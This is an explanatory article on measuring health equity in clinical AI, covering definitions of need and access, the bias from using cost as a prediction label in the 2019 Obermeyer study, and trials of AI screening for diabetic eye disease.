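# Measuring Health Equity in Clinical AI: Need, Access, Quality and Outcomes Across Socio-Economic Groups

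## What health equity means and what a clinical AI system can be measured on

Health equity is the absence of unfair, avoidable or remediable differences in health between groups of people. Clinical AI is software that learns from medical data and helps clinicians and health services make decisions such as whom to test, whom to call in for an appointment and which scan to read first. Health bodies, developers and regulators say that such software should advance health equity. Checking whether it does requires first deciding what to measure, which most writing on the subject does not do. Efird, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Recommended guidelines concerning artificial intelligence and health equity*, found that only 22 of 166 articles defined health equity.

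### Definitions of health equity

Articles that do define the term mostly follow the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's *Health equity* describes equity as "the absence of unfair, avoidable or remediable differences among groups of people". The groups may be defined socially, economically, demographically or geographically, or by sex, ethnicity, disability or similar characteristics. WHO adds that everyone should be able to attain their full potential for health and well-being.

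In an older definition from the early 1990s, Margaret Whitehead described health inequities as differences in health that are unnecessary, avoidable, unfair and unjust. She wrote to raise awareness among a general audience and said she had no technical purpose. Her definition is hard to measure with, because two people can look at the same gap in survival between a rich district and a poor one and disagree about whether it was avoidable. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) Center for Health Equity calls the definition clear and compelling but objects that it "does not guide measurement".

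In *Defining equity in health* (2003), Braveman and Gruskin define equity in health as the absence of systematic disparities in health, or in its major social determinants, between groups at different levels of a social hierarchy. Social determinants are the conditions that shape health, such as housing, work and health care itself. A group's level in the hierarchy depends on its wealth, power or prestige. "Systematic" means that the link between disadvantage and worse health is significant and frequent or persistent. An analyst who adopts this definition needs a ranking of groups by advantage, a measure of health, and evidence that the two are associated over time. The analyst does not have to establish the cause, as long as current science makes it reasonable to think that social factors contribute at some point.

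Braveman and Gruskin deliberately left the word "avoidable" out of their definition of health equity. The word is redundant, because calling a difference unfair already implies that somebody could avoid it. It can also do harm. Some gaps would close only if a society changed its economic structure, and the difficulty of that change should not make them count as less inequitable. The word also doesn't specify who should avoid the difference, whether patients, their government or the international community.

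Their definition excludes differences in health that do not put a disadvantaged group at a further disadvantage. Braveman (2014), in *What Are Health Disparities and Health Equity?*, gives two examples: the higher rate of arm injuries among professional tennis players, and a hypothetical disease that is more common among millionaires. The definition also rules out measures that ignore social groups. WHO's World Health Report for 2000 measured how widely health varied among the individuals in a country, without grouping them by income, ethnicity or any other characteristic. Braveman and Gruskin welcomed the attention to distribution but objected that such a measure cannot show whether the poor are sicker than the rich.

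The 2003 definition still requires judgement, but it replaces the question of whether anyone could have avoided the gap with the question of which groups are disadvantaged, which is usually easier to answer from data.

### Equity, equality and fairness

WHO's *Glossary* for health inequality monitoring defines a health inequality as a measured difference in health between subgroups, and a health inequity as a difference that is unfair, avoidable or remediable. An inequality is therefore not always an inequity, and WHO also allows that the absence of a difference may be inequitable. For example, if two groups visit diabetes clinics at the same rate although one of them has far more diabetes, their equal use of the clinics is probably inequitable.

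Equality can also refer to how people are treated. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) defines equality in its glossary as giving everyone the same treatment whatever their starting point. It defines equity as treating like cases alike and unlike cases differently, so that everyone attains their full potential. This definition of equity can be abused, because somebody has to decide which cases are unlike. Braveman and Gruskin point to countries where those in power have defended worse conditions for women as appropriate to women's different roles. For this reason, Braveman and Gruskin keep equality of measurable outcomes as a reference point, even though equity is the goal.

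"Fairness", as machine learning researchers use the word, is narrower than health equity. Matos and colleagues consider a prediction model fair if neither its outputs nor the decisions that follow from them systematically disadvantage people by age, race, sex, socio-economic status or another protected attribute. Researchers usually check for fairness with a group fairness metric, which compares a model's outputs or errors between groups of patients.

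A model can pass a fairness check without improving health equity. Even if it detects a disease equally well in rich and poor patients, poor patients may still die sooner because fewer of them reach a clinic that uses it. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) suggest that metrics of this kind appeal to computer scientists partly because they cover a single computational system and leave out the society around it. They also argue that fairness is a contested idea, so disputes over which metric is correct are often disputes about values. When a technical paper calls a model fair, it is therefore useful to check which metric the paper used.

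### How a clinical prediction model works

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a health outcome now (a diagnostic model) or will develop it within some period (a prognostic model). Developers start with the records of past patients, each containing inputs, such as age, symptoms and laboratory results, and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model has to predict. A statistical or machine learning method then adjusts the model until its estimates fit the labels as closely as possible. For a new patient, who has no label yet, the clinic enters the inputs and the model returns a risk score, such as 0.15, or 15%.

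The choice of label deserves as much scrutiny as the method. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) treats choosing a label as a separate step of development, after data collection and before any algorithm runs. Its example is childbirth in the United States, where Black mothers die at three times the rate of white mothers. A general-purpose label for "maternal complications" might overlook conditions that particularly affect Black mothers, such as fibroids, and refining the algorithm later would not correct the omission.

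A score affects a patient's health only if it leads to action, so someone has to set a decision threshold, the probability at or above which the clinic acts, and specify what the action is. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, first asks what decision a tool changes, and says that a tool without a linked action is rarely ready for practice.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the ADNEX model as a case study. ADNEX estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. The usual recommendation is advanced surgery if the probability is at least 10% and conservative surgery if it is lower. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every one that a woman with cancer needs. Clinicians from several countries thought thresholds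 from 5% to 40% could be reasonable. At 5%, up to 19 unnecessary operations are accepted for every needed one, and at 40%, up to three for every two. Choosing a threshold therefore requires a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is, which statistics alone cannot supply.

Van Calster and colleagues tested the ADNEX model on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold, the model flagged 578 women as high risk. Four measures describe its performance.

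| Measure | Definition | ADNEX result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the disease whom the model flags | 414 of 434 (95%) |
| False positive rate | Share of people without the disease whom the model flags | 164 of 460 (36%) |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who have the disease | 414 of 578 (72%) |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs | 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted |

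Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of patients without it whom the model flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, which is closer to what a clinician looking at a result needs to know. It depends on how common the disease is, and *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* lists this dependence among the limitations of such measures. Nearly half the women in the ADNEX data had a malignant tumour. If one in ten had, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would have produced a positive predictive value of about 23% instead of 72%. Rich and poor groups rarely have the same amount of disease, so their positive predictive values can differ even when the model's sensitivity and false positive rate are the same for both.

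All four measures rely on the assumption that the label is correct. This is fairly safe for an ovarian tumour, because a pathologist can examine the tissue after surgery. For many other conditions, the label is whatever the record contains, such as a diagnosis code, a prescription or a bill.

### Turning a concept into a number

A person's need for care and their socio-economic status can't be measured directly. Jacobs and Wallach call such things unobservable constructs. Operationalising one means inferring it from something observable, which always relies on assumptions that can be stated and tested.

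Measurement starts with choosing an observable quantity. For socio-economic position, a person's place in society by income, wealth, education or occupation, the simplest choice is income alone, but even income must be recorded with care. Jacobs and Wallach recount how the United Kingdom's Universal Credit system totalled a claimant's wages over a one-month period that began when the person applied. If a worker received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same period, and the system would then treat the worker as earning £2,000 a month and reduce the benefit.

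The next step is to argue that the quantity tracks the concept. One test is reliability, which means that the number should not change if nothing about the person has changed. Many US school districts score teachers by the growth in their pupils' test results, and one respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. Validity is harder to establish and is a matter of degree. An analyst asks whether the number covers the whole concept (income misses a low-earning artist's large inheritance), whether it agrees with measures already tested, and whether it also measures something else. Health-care cost reflects access as well as illness, so a US model that used it as a proxy for need underestimated the needs of Black patients.

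Finally, someone has to decide whether a measure is for monitoring, which in WHO's sense means collecting it routinely to assess progress, or is a target to optimise. A model's label is always a target, because training pulls the predictions towards the label, including any error in it. Other measures become targets when people attach rewards to them. Once school districts used the teacher scores to decide who kept their jobs, teachers began to teach to the test and schools manipulated their results. The same could happen to a measure of equity. A hospital can learn from tracking the difference in a model's sensitivity between richer and poorer patients. But if the developer trains the model to eliminate that difference, its disappearance is much weaker evidence that poorer patients are better off.

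### From need to outcome

WHO asks health services to be of high quality, and to be available, accessible and acceptable to everyone when they need them. That request contains most of a chain that runs from need, through access and quality, to outcome. Need is what a person's health calls for. Access is whether a person with a need can reach and use care. Quality is how well the care, or the prediction, serves a person who has reached it. Outcome is what then happens to the person's health. (WHO's indicator terms differ a little here: deaths and illness come under "impact", and "outcome" usually includes how many people a service covers.)

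A man with early kidney disease needs care whether or not anyone has noticed the disease. He gains access if he can register with a doctor and take a morning off work for the appointment. Quality depends on whether the doctor, perhaps prompted by a risk score, orders the right test and prescribes the right treatment. The outcome is the state of his kidneys ten years later.

Losses along the chain compound. If 80% of people with a disease reach care, and care serves 90% of those well, then 72% of people with the disease are served well. A study that looks only at patients in the clinic will report 90%.

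A clinical prediction model affects this chain at several points, some much easier to measure than others. Its errors are a matter of quality, and a developer can compare them between groups using existing records, provided the labels are sound. The model also affects access when its score determines who gets a place on a programme. To measure its effect on outcomes, researchers must follow patients over time and compare them with similar patients whose care did not involve the model. Outcomes also depend on housing, work and income, which no prediction model changes. It is therefore reasonable to assess whether a model narrows or widens disparities at the points it affects, but not to hold it responsible for health equity as a whole.

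### Northside and Southside

Two invented districts, affluent Northside and deprived Southside, illustrate these ideas. Each has 1,000 adults, and the same disease occurs in both.

| District | Adults | Truly have the disease | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northside (affluent) | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Southside (deprived) | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

The local health service wants to use a clinical prediction model to find the people who are ill. The 100 and the 200 include everyone with the disease, diagnosed or not. A real health service would not have either figure, because its records show only people who have been tested.

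## Need: illness, capacity to benefit, and the use of cost as a stand-in

Southside has 200 people with the disease and Northside has 100. If need means illness, Southside needs twice as much care. If need means how much people would benefit from care, the comparison also depends on how well treatment works in each district. Developers of clinical prediction models choose between these definitions, often without noticing, when they pick a label for the model to predict.

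### Who decides that a person is in need

Bradshaw (1972), in *Taxonomy of social need*, described four definitions of need that administrators and researchers were already using. They differ in whose judgement or behaviour determines whether a need exists.

| Kind of need | Who counts as being in need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | People who fall short of a standard that experts set | Experts disagree, and their standards reflect their values |
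| Felt | People who say they need a service | Some don't know the service exists or are reluctant to admit needing help |
| Expressed | People who ask for the service | Many people who feel a need never ask |
| Comparative | People who resemble those already receiving the service | The existing level of supply may itself be wrong |

Health records come closest to measuring expressed need, since most people appear in them because they sought care. Bradshaw noted that health services used waiting lists to measure unmet need, although the lists miss people whose disease has not yet caused symptoms. People may also need and want a service but not ask for it because of stigma, distance, charges or off-putting procedures, or because they have not heard of it. Several of these obstacles are probably worse for poorer people, so a measure based on requests for care will tend to understate their need.

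Some local health authorities used comparative need when they kept registers of babies at risk. Staff gave special attention to babies whose circumstances had been associated with handicap in the past, such as a forceps delivery or an older mother. A model trained on who received a service in the past works in much the same way, with more variables. If the service has never reached Southside, the people who most resemble its past users will live in Northside.

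### Illness or capacity to benefit

The definition of normative need does not specify which standard experts should apply. Culyer (2001), in *Equity*, argues against using illness. He says a person needs health care only if it would improve their health, prevent it from getting worse or postpone their death. Their capacity to benefit is the difference between their predicted health with care and without it over some period, and their need is the amount of spending required to exhaust that capacity. Two people with different capacities to benefit can therefore have the same need, if exhausting each capacity requires the same spending.

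The UK's National Health Service often defines need as capacity to benefit, according to HealthKnowledge's *Concepts of Need and Social Justice*. This capacity changes with medical knowledge. When a drug becomes available for a previously untreatable disease, patients with that disease acquire a need for it, even though they are no sicker than before.

Two invented patients, Ruth and Tom, show how much the definitions can differ. Each has a health score from 0 to 100, where 100 is full health. Ruth has an advanced illness, and her score next year will be 20 with or without treatment. Tom is moderately ill, and his score will be 60 without treatment and 90 with it. If need means illness, measured as the distance from full health without treatment, Ruth's need is 80 and Tom's is 40. If need means capacity to benefit, measured as the gain from treatment, Ruth's need is 0 and Tom's is 30. A model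 trained to predict illness would rank Ruth ahead of Tom for treatment, even though it would not help her.

Solberg, Barra and colleagues (2023), in *Severity as a moral qualifier of malady*, accept that if need is defined by capacity to benefit, a person in terrible pain that no intervention can relieve has no health-care need. But they add that carers can do something even for the most severe conditions, such as providing comfort. Ruth's zero capacity to benefit therefore applies to one treatment, and she may benefit greatly from palliative care. A developer who uses this definition has to specify which treatment or care the benefit would come from.

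Some countries combine the two ideas. Norway sets priorities by a treatment's benefit and cost and by the severity of the illness, which it calculates from the good years of life a patient stands to lose. As *Adaptation and illness severity* explains, this means spending more to achieve the same benefit for a severely ill person than for a mildly ill one. Ruth would still not receive the treatment, because it would not help her, but a patient who was sicker than Tom and would benefit as much would be treated before him.

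Hospital physiotherapy triage policies mention illness and risk more often than benefit. *Operationalisation of health equity principles in physiotherapy hospital triage policies* counted 135 references to perceived health need, from 13 organisations, and 38 to a greater potential to benefit, from 10.

Capacity to benefit is the better definition of need for deciding who gets a place on a particular programme, because a place that helps nobody is wasted. However, illness is easier to observe, and it avoids a bias in measuring capacity to benefit, which depends partly on which diseases researchers have chosen to study. Under that definition, a group whose illnesses have attracted little research will seem to need less.

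### Equal treatment for equal need

Horizontal equity means treating like people alike, and vertical equity means treating unlike people differently, in proportion to their differences. Culyer applies both principles to need, so people with equal needs should receive equal care and people with greater needs should receive more.

Suppose the health service has 150 places on a care programme for the disease, and that need means illness. The two districts have 300 ill people between them, so horizontal equity requires that each of them has a 50% chance of a place, which means 50 places for Northside and 100 for Southside. An equal split of 75 places each would cover 75% of ill people in Northside but only 37.5% in Southside. When some patients are sicker than others, vertical equity might require the programme to give the sicker patients more of a nurse's time.

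Neither principle guarantees equal health. Culyer imagines two equally ill patients, Charlie and Dawn, who would each need the same spending to exhaust their capacity to benefit. There isn't enough money for both. Horizontal equity requires an equal split, but treatment works much better for Dawn, so Dawn ends up healthier than Charlie, who could have benefited from some of Dawn's share.

Culyer and Wagstaff (1992) found in *Need, equity and equality in health and health care* that such anomalies arise whether a health service shares out money equally per head, by need, by initial health or by capacity to benefit. Culyer concludes that services should choose which needs to meet with the aim of distributing health itself more equally. That is a demanding standard for a prediction model, which usually affects who receives care much more than how healthy they become. It is easier to check whether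 people with equal needs get equal care, provided the data contain a sound measure of need.

### What happens when cost stands in for need

Insurers and hospitals record what they spend on each patient, and sicker patients cost more on average, so cost is a convenient label for a model meant to predict need. The label works badly if some groups receive less care for the same illness.

Suppose that spending on each person with the disease is £3,000 a year in Northside but only £1,500 in Southside, where fewer patients see a specialist. The disease then costs £300,000 a year in each district. Even with accurate spending figures, a health service that shared out its 150 places in proportion to spending would give 75 to each district, although Southside has twice as many ill people.

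Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this problem in a commercial product already affecting millions of US patients. Health systems used its risk score to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The model used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider it for other patients above the 55th.

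The researchers had the scores, the model's inputs and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could check the score's calibration first against illness and then against cost. If the score were equally well calibrated for both groups, Black and White patients with the same score would later have the same average level of illness, or the same average cost.

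| Later result for patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was well calibrated for cost in both groups, but not for illness. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function.

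The two findings are compatible because the hospital's Black patients generated less spending when equally ill. Their care cost an average of $1,801 less a year with the number of chronic conditions held constant, and $1,144 less with the specific conditions held constant. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Predicting cost more accurately therefore does not make the score a better guide to illness, and an auditor who checked the score only against actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) argues more generally that a model can pass group fairness metrics while predicting the wrong quantity, and proposes testing for that separately.

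The study compared patients by race, so it does not show how large the gap would be between rich and poor patients. But Obermeyer and colleagues give poverty as one of two likely explanations for the lower spending. Every patient in the study had insurance, yet poor patients may still lack transport, be unable to leave work or children, or not know when to seek care. The other explanation is race itself, through discrimination, mistrust or poorer communication with doctors. The barriers that come with poverty should reduce spending on poor patients of any race.

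### A simulated swap and a retrained model

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated in two ways how the make-up of the programme might change, and the results are easy to confuse.

The first was a simulation that did not change the model. The researchers compared a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients at or above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Black patients made up 11.9% of the whole sample.

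In the second, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in the label, which was total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of active chronic conditions. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest, counting only patients left out of the training data.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
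|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Replacing cost with chronic conditions as the label raised the Black share from 14.1% to 26.7%, a large increase but much smaller than the one in the simulation. The simulation relied on how ill each patient turned out to be, which is not known when a model makes its prediction, and it only ever replaced White patients with Black ones. The 26.7% is therefore a better guide to what a hospital could expect from changing the label. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still mistakenly credits relabelling with the simulation's rise to 46.5%.

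The second experiment isolates label choice bias, the error that comes from training a model on a recorded label instead of what its users care about. This bias can be hard to spot. All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a developer comparing their overall accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one. Yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

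Doctors made the final decisions on enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference between these two figures could easily be due to chance. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have given 26.9%.

### What has changed since 2019

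The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and also found that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, an excess of 48,772 conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With the same inputs and training process, the new label reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

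One company's experiment did not remove the bias from the rest of the industry. In a 2023 interview for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI improve health without perpetuating bias*, Obermeyer supported using algorithms to direct help to patients early, but said that many of those used for this still had the same bias.

Newer research supports this explanation. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) compared two simple models built on the original study's inputs, one trained on cost and the other on the number of chronic conditions. Training on conditions substantially reduced the gap. The difference due to the label was 0.47 conditions (interval 0.35 to 0.58) among patients who averaged 1.35 conditions. An audit for subgroups with inaccurate predictions flagged none for the model trained on conditions.

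That is good evidence against using cost as a label, but weaker evidence that the replacement is sound, because the audit evaluated the models on the same recorded conditions that the better model was trained to predict.

### Recorded illness is also a proxy

A chronic condition appears in the data only after a clinician has diagnosed and recorded it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis and barriers to access among the sources of error in medical labels, and warns that models trained on these labels reproduce the error.

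Suppose doctors have diagnosed all 100 people with the disease in Northside but only 100 of the 200 in Southside. Recorded illness is then equal in the two districts, so a health service that allocated places by diagnoses instead of spending would still give 75 to each.

The problem was less severe at the hospital in the 2019 study, since changing the label clearly made a difference there. But its Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than its White patients, 4.31 a year against 4.94, despite having more chronic conditions. They had fewer routine chances to be diagnosed, so the count of conditions probably understates how much sicker they were. The blood tests and blood pressure readings are a useful check because they don't depend on a diagnosis code, though they exist only for patients who were tested. Selective testing affects most measures that come from health records.

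*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before a hospital uses it, sets three conditions for a measure of need in an equity audit. The measure must not derive from the model's label or from the data used to construct that label. A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of service use. It must also come from outside the data fed to the model. If no available measure meets all three conditions, the audit can inform the hospital but cannot be used to pass or fail the model.

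Under these rules, a count of recorded conditions could be used to audit a cost model only if the diagnoses came from a source other than the insurance claims the model uses. The count could not be used to audit a model trained on it. To audit that model, a hospital might examine a random sample of people from both districts, including some who never visit a doctor. This would be expensive, but the sample could be far smaller than the data required to train a model.

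### Predicting benefit instead of illness

Even a perfect measure of illness would not identify the patients a programme helps. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems want to find the patients who will benefit most. Because this is difficult, health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest need, so that they only have to predict illness.

The patients at highest risk are not always those who would benefit most. For example, a programme might reduce one group's risk of a hospital admission next year from 60% to 55%, and another group's from 30% to 10%. For every 100 patients enrolled from each group, it would prevent 5 admissions in the first and 20 in the second. A model that predicts admissions accurately would still rank the first group higher.

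Predicting benefit is harder because Culyer's definition compares a patient's health with care to their health without it. Records contain only one of the two for each patient, so there is no label to train on. Researchers have to estimate the difference from groups, ideally by assigning places in the programme at random and seeing which kinds of patient do better with it than without it. The 2019 study could not do this, so it had very little evidence about which patients the programme helped, although its evidence about who was ill was good. It did include checks to rule out a large effect of the programme on patients' health within the year, because such an effect would have distorted the comparison of scores with illness.

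Avoidable cost, the second of their three labels, partly captures capacity to benefit. Care management works mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that lead to emergency visits and hospital stays, so patients likely to incur those costs are plausible candidates for it. But the label measures the costs a patient incurred, which may differ from the costs the programme could have prevented.

Some recent theoretical work also keeps the older assumption that need can be judged by illness, without considering capacity to benefit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats a patient's chronic illnesses and cost of care as two parts of one outcome, so the analyst does not have to choose between them. However, its health-care example defines a mistake as enrolling a healthy person or leaving out a very sick one, whether or not the programme would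 have helped either.

A model that did predict benefit could still be inequitable. In *Efficiency, equity and equality in health and health care*, Culyer (2015) gives the example of the rural poor in a low-income country, whose treatment may be very effective but costs more to deliver than treatment for well-off city dwellers. A ranking by benefit per pound could therefore favour the rich. Southside patients could lose out in a similar way if they miss the programme's daytime appointments because they can't leave work. A trial would then find that the programme helps them less, and a model trained on the trial would send the places to Northside, even though evening appointments might change the result.

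## Access: measuring who reaches care, and who reaches the AI tool

Southside patients who miss a daytime appointment because they can't leave work have an access problem. Access has four parts: availability, affordability, acceptability and actual use. A service is available if it is within reach and has room, and affordable if people can cover the fees, fares and lost wages. It is acceptable if people are willing to use it, which depends on factors such as language, trust and stigma. Actual use can still be low at a free eye clinic with plenty of room if few people in the district know that diabetes can damage eyesight.

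### Potential and realised access

Much research on access still relies on a scheme that Aday and Andersen published in 1974. The scheme, as described in Lurie's *Measuring Disparities in Access to Care*, separates predisposing, enabling and need factors. Predisposing factors, such as age and beliefs about medicine, affect how inclined a person is to seek care. Enabling factors, such as insurance, income and transport, make it possible to get care. Need factors describe how ill the person is. Later versions of the scheme use "potential access" for the characteristics of services and people that make use more likely, and "realised access" for use itself. They treat access as equitable if people receive services according to need. If two people are equally ill and only the richer one sees a specialist because of income, access is inequitable because it depends on an enabling factor.

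Records of use leave out the burden on patients of reaching care. A US presidential commission said in 1983 that people should be able to secure adequate care "without excessive burdens". If two women attend an eye examination and one loses a day's pay to do so, a count of visits won't show the difference.

In 1993 the US Institute of Medicine defined access as the timely use of health services to achieve "the best possible health outcomes". This definition makes access hard to separate from quality. Lurie gives the example of kidney transplants. Medicare, a US public insurance programme, covers people with kidney failure, yet African American patients receive fewer transplants than White patients. A substantial part of the difference seems to arise because doctors don't discuss or recommend the operation. These patients have access to a doctor, but the doctor's poor care leaves them without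 access to a transplant. Analysts can avoid this confusion by naming the service they mean.

### Correcting visits for need

A raw count of visits is a poor measure of access because ill people should visit more often. Need-standardised use corrects for this. The analyst predicts how many visits each income group would make if only need mattered, and compares the prediction with the actual number.

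Suppose that everyone in Southside earns less than everyone in Northside, and that the 2,000 adults are divided by income into four groups of 500. Across both districts, adults with the disease average six visits a year and adults without it average one. The poorest group has 120 adults with the disease and 380 without it, so its predicted number of visits a year is 120 × 6 + 380 × 1 = 1,100.

| Income group (500 adults each) | Ill adults | Actual visits | Visits predicted from need | Actual divided by predicted |
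|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 120 | 920 | 1,100 | 0.84 |
| Second | 80 | 900 | 900 | 1.00 |
| Third | 60 | 860 | 800 | 1.08 |
| Richest | 40 | 820 | 700 | 1.17 |

After standardisation, the poorest group makes 16% fewer visits than expected for its need, and the richest makes 17% more. The raw counts alone would suggest that the service favours the poor, who make 12% more visits than the rich.

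In practice, analysts use a regression with several measures of need, such as age, self-rated health and chronic conditions. They usually include income in the regression, then hold it constant when predicting visits. If they left income out, the low use of care among poor, sick people would make illness appear to call for fewer visits than it does.

The method uses the average of existing care as its standard, so every group can score 1.00 even if every ill person gets too little care. It also needs a measure of illness that doesn't depend on having seen a doctor, because otherwise undiagnosed disease in the poorest group would lower the prediction for that group and hide part of the shortfall.

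A survey of the whole population can supply such a measure. *How equitable are psychological therapy services in South East London now?* compared people referred to the National Health Service (NHS) talking therapy service in Southwark with local survey participants who had diagnosable mental health problems. Patients referred by their general practitioner (GP) differed from the survey group on all six characteristics examined, including employment and receipt of benefits. Patients who referred themselves differed only in age band and employment, with more of them out of work. Self-referral therefore brought in a group more like the people in need than GP referral did.

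### Eye screening during a clinic visit

Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices anything, so US guidelines recommend regular eye examinations, which usually require a separate appointment with an eye specialist. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) tested IDx-DR, a system that removes the extra appointment. Staff at the diabetes clinic photograph each retina twice, and within a minute the software reports whether the patient has diabetic eye disease, without needing a doctor to confirm the result.

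The ACCESS trial randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 at a Johns Hopkins diabetes centre in Baltimore to one of two groups. About a third came from households with incomes below $50,000, and 47% had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. One group had an AI eye examination during their visit. The other received a referral to an eye specialist and a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered. All 81 patients in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group within six months.

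These patients had already come to the clinic and agreed to take part, which makes the 100% result less surprising. The trial is still strong evidence that the second appointment was the obstacle, because explaining the need for an examination had so little effect.

The trial is weak evidence about the gap between rich and poor, because completion rates in the referral group did not clearly differ by income. The trial's tables imply that only about 23% of patients with household incomes below $50,000 completed an examination after referral, and only about 21% of those with higher reported incomes.

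The software flagged 25 of the 81 patients, and 16 of these (64%) saw an eye specialist within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the referral group, but the 64% covers only patients who had just received an abnormal result, while the 22% covers the whole referral group. Counting everyone, 16 of 81 patients in the AI group and 18 of 82 in the referral group saw a specialist, which is almost the same proportion. None of the 18 had eye disease, whereas all 16 had an abnormal result from the software. Judging by a retina specialist's review of the images, however, about 15 of the 25 flagged patients did not have the disease, so many of those 16 results were probably false positives.

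The trial did not measure treatment or eyesight. One of the affiliations its authors list is Digital Diagnostics, which makes the system.

Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, studied the same system in routine use among adults. They compared Johns Hopkins primary care clinics that introduced it between 2019 and 2021 with clinics that did not, covering more than 17,000 patients with diabetes in each year. After adjustment for differences between patients, the share who had an annual eye test rose by 7.6 percentage points more at the AI clinics than at the others (interval 5.2 to 10.1). The unadjusted rates by area deprivation index, which scores how deprived a patient's neighbourhood is, show where the increase occurred.

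| Neighbourhood | AI clinics, 2019 | AI clinics, 2021 | Other clinics, 2019 | Other clinics, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least deprived quarter | 53.7% | 53.7% | 39.5% | 40.0% |
| Second quarter | 44.9% | 56.2% | 40.3% | 40.8% |
| Third quarter | 46.0% | 53.5% | 41.0% | 40.9% |
| Most deprived quarter | 45.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% | 38.4% |

At the AI clinics, the rate for patients from the most deprived neighbourhoods started 8.4 percentage points below the rate for those from the least deprived and ended 1.2 points above it. This happened because the rate rose in the most deprived quarter while it stayed the same in the least deprived quarter. The rate for patients with Medicaid also rose, from 30.2% to 43.8%, but remained far below the 64.9% for patients with military insurance.

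This evidence that AI screening can narrow a socio-economic gap is better than the trial's. But the clinics were not chosen at random, the pandemic fell between the two years, and the least deprived quarter at the AI clinics contained only about 420 patients a year. Patients who did not speak English gained only 2.2 points, but there were too few of them (130 in 2021) to tell whether the system failed them.

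An AI examination counted as a completed test, so the rise shows that more patients had their eyes photographed. Huang and colleagues did not measure how many of those with a positive result later saw an eye doctor.

### From a positive result to an eye doctor

Many patients don't attend recommended follow-up after a diabetic eye examination. In *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination*, Bonilla-Escobar, Atta and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,121 eye examinations from a network of 75 primary care clinics in Pennsylvania. Ophthalmologists graded the images without AI, and each examination led to a recommendation for follow-up. Only 32.3% of the examinations were followed by an eye-care visit within six months, although the researchers may have missed some visits outside the health system.

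Poverty did not predict who dropped out. The follow-up rate was 32.0% for patients from ZIP codes where less than 10% of residents were poor, and 34.1% where 30% to 40% were. Prompt contact made more difference. Patients whom staff contacted on the same or the next day had 63% lower odds of dropping out than those contacted after more than two months or not at all.

An AI system can give the result on the spot, and a randomised trial in Rwanda called RAIDERS tested whether this makes patients more likely to attend a referral. It screened 827 patients, and 275 met the criteria for referral. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that 51.5% of those who got the AI's result immediately attended their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. Both groups needed the same follow-up, so this is a fairer comparison than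 the one in ACCESS, though the difference only just reached statistical significance.

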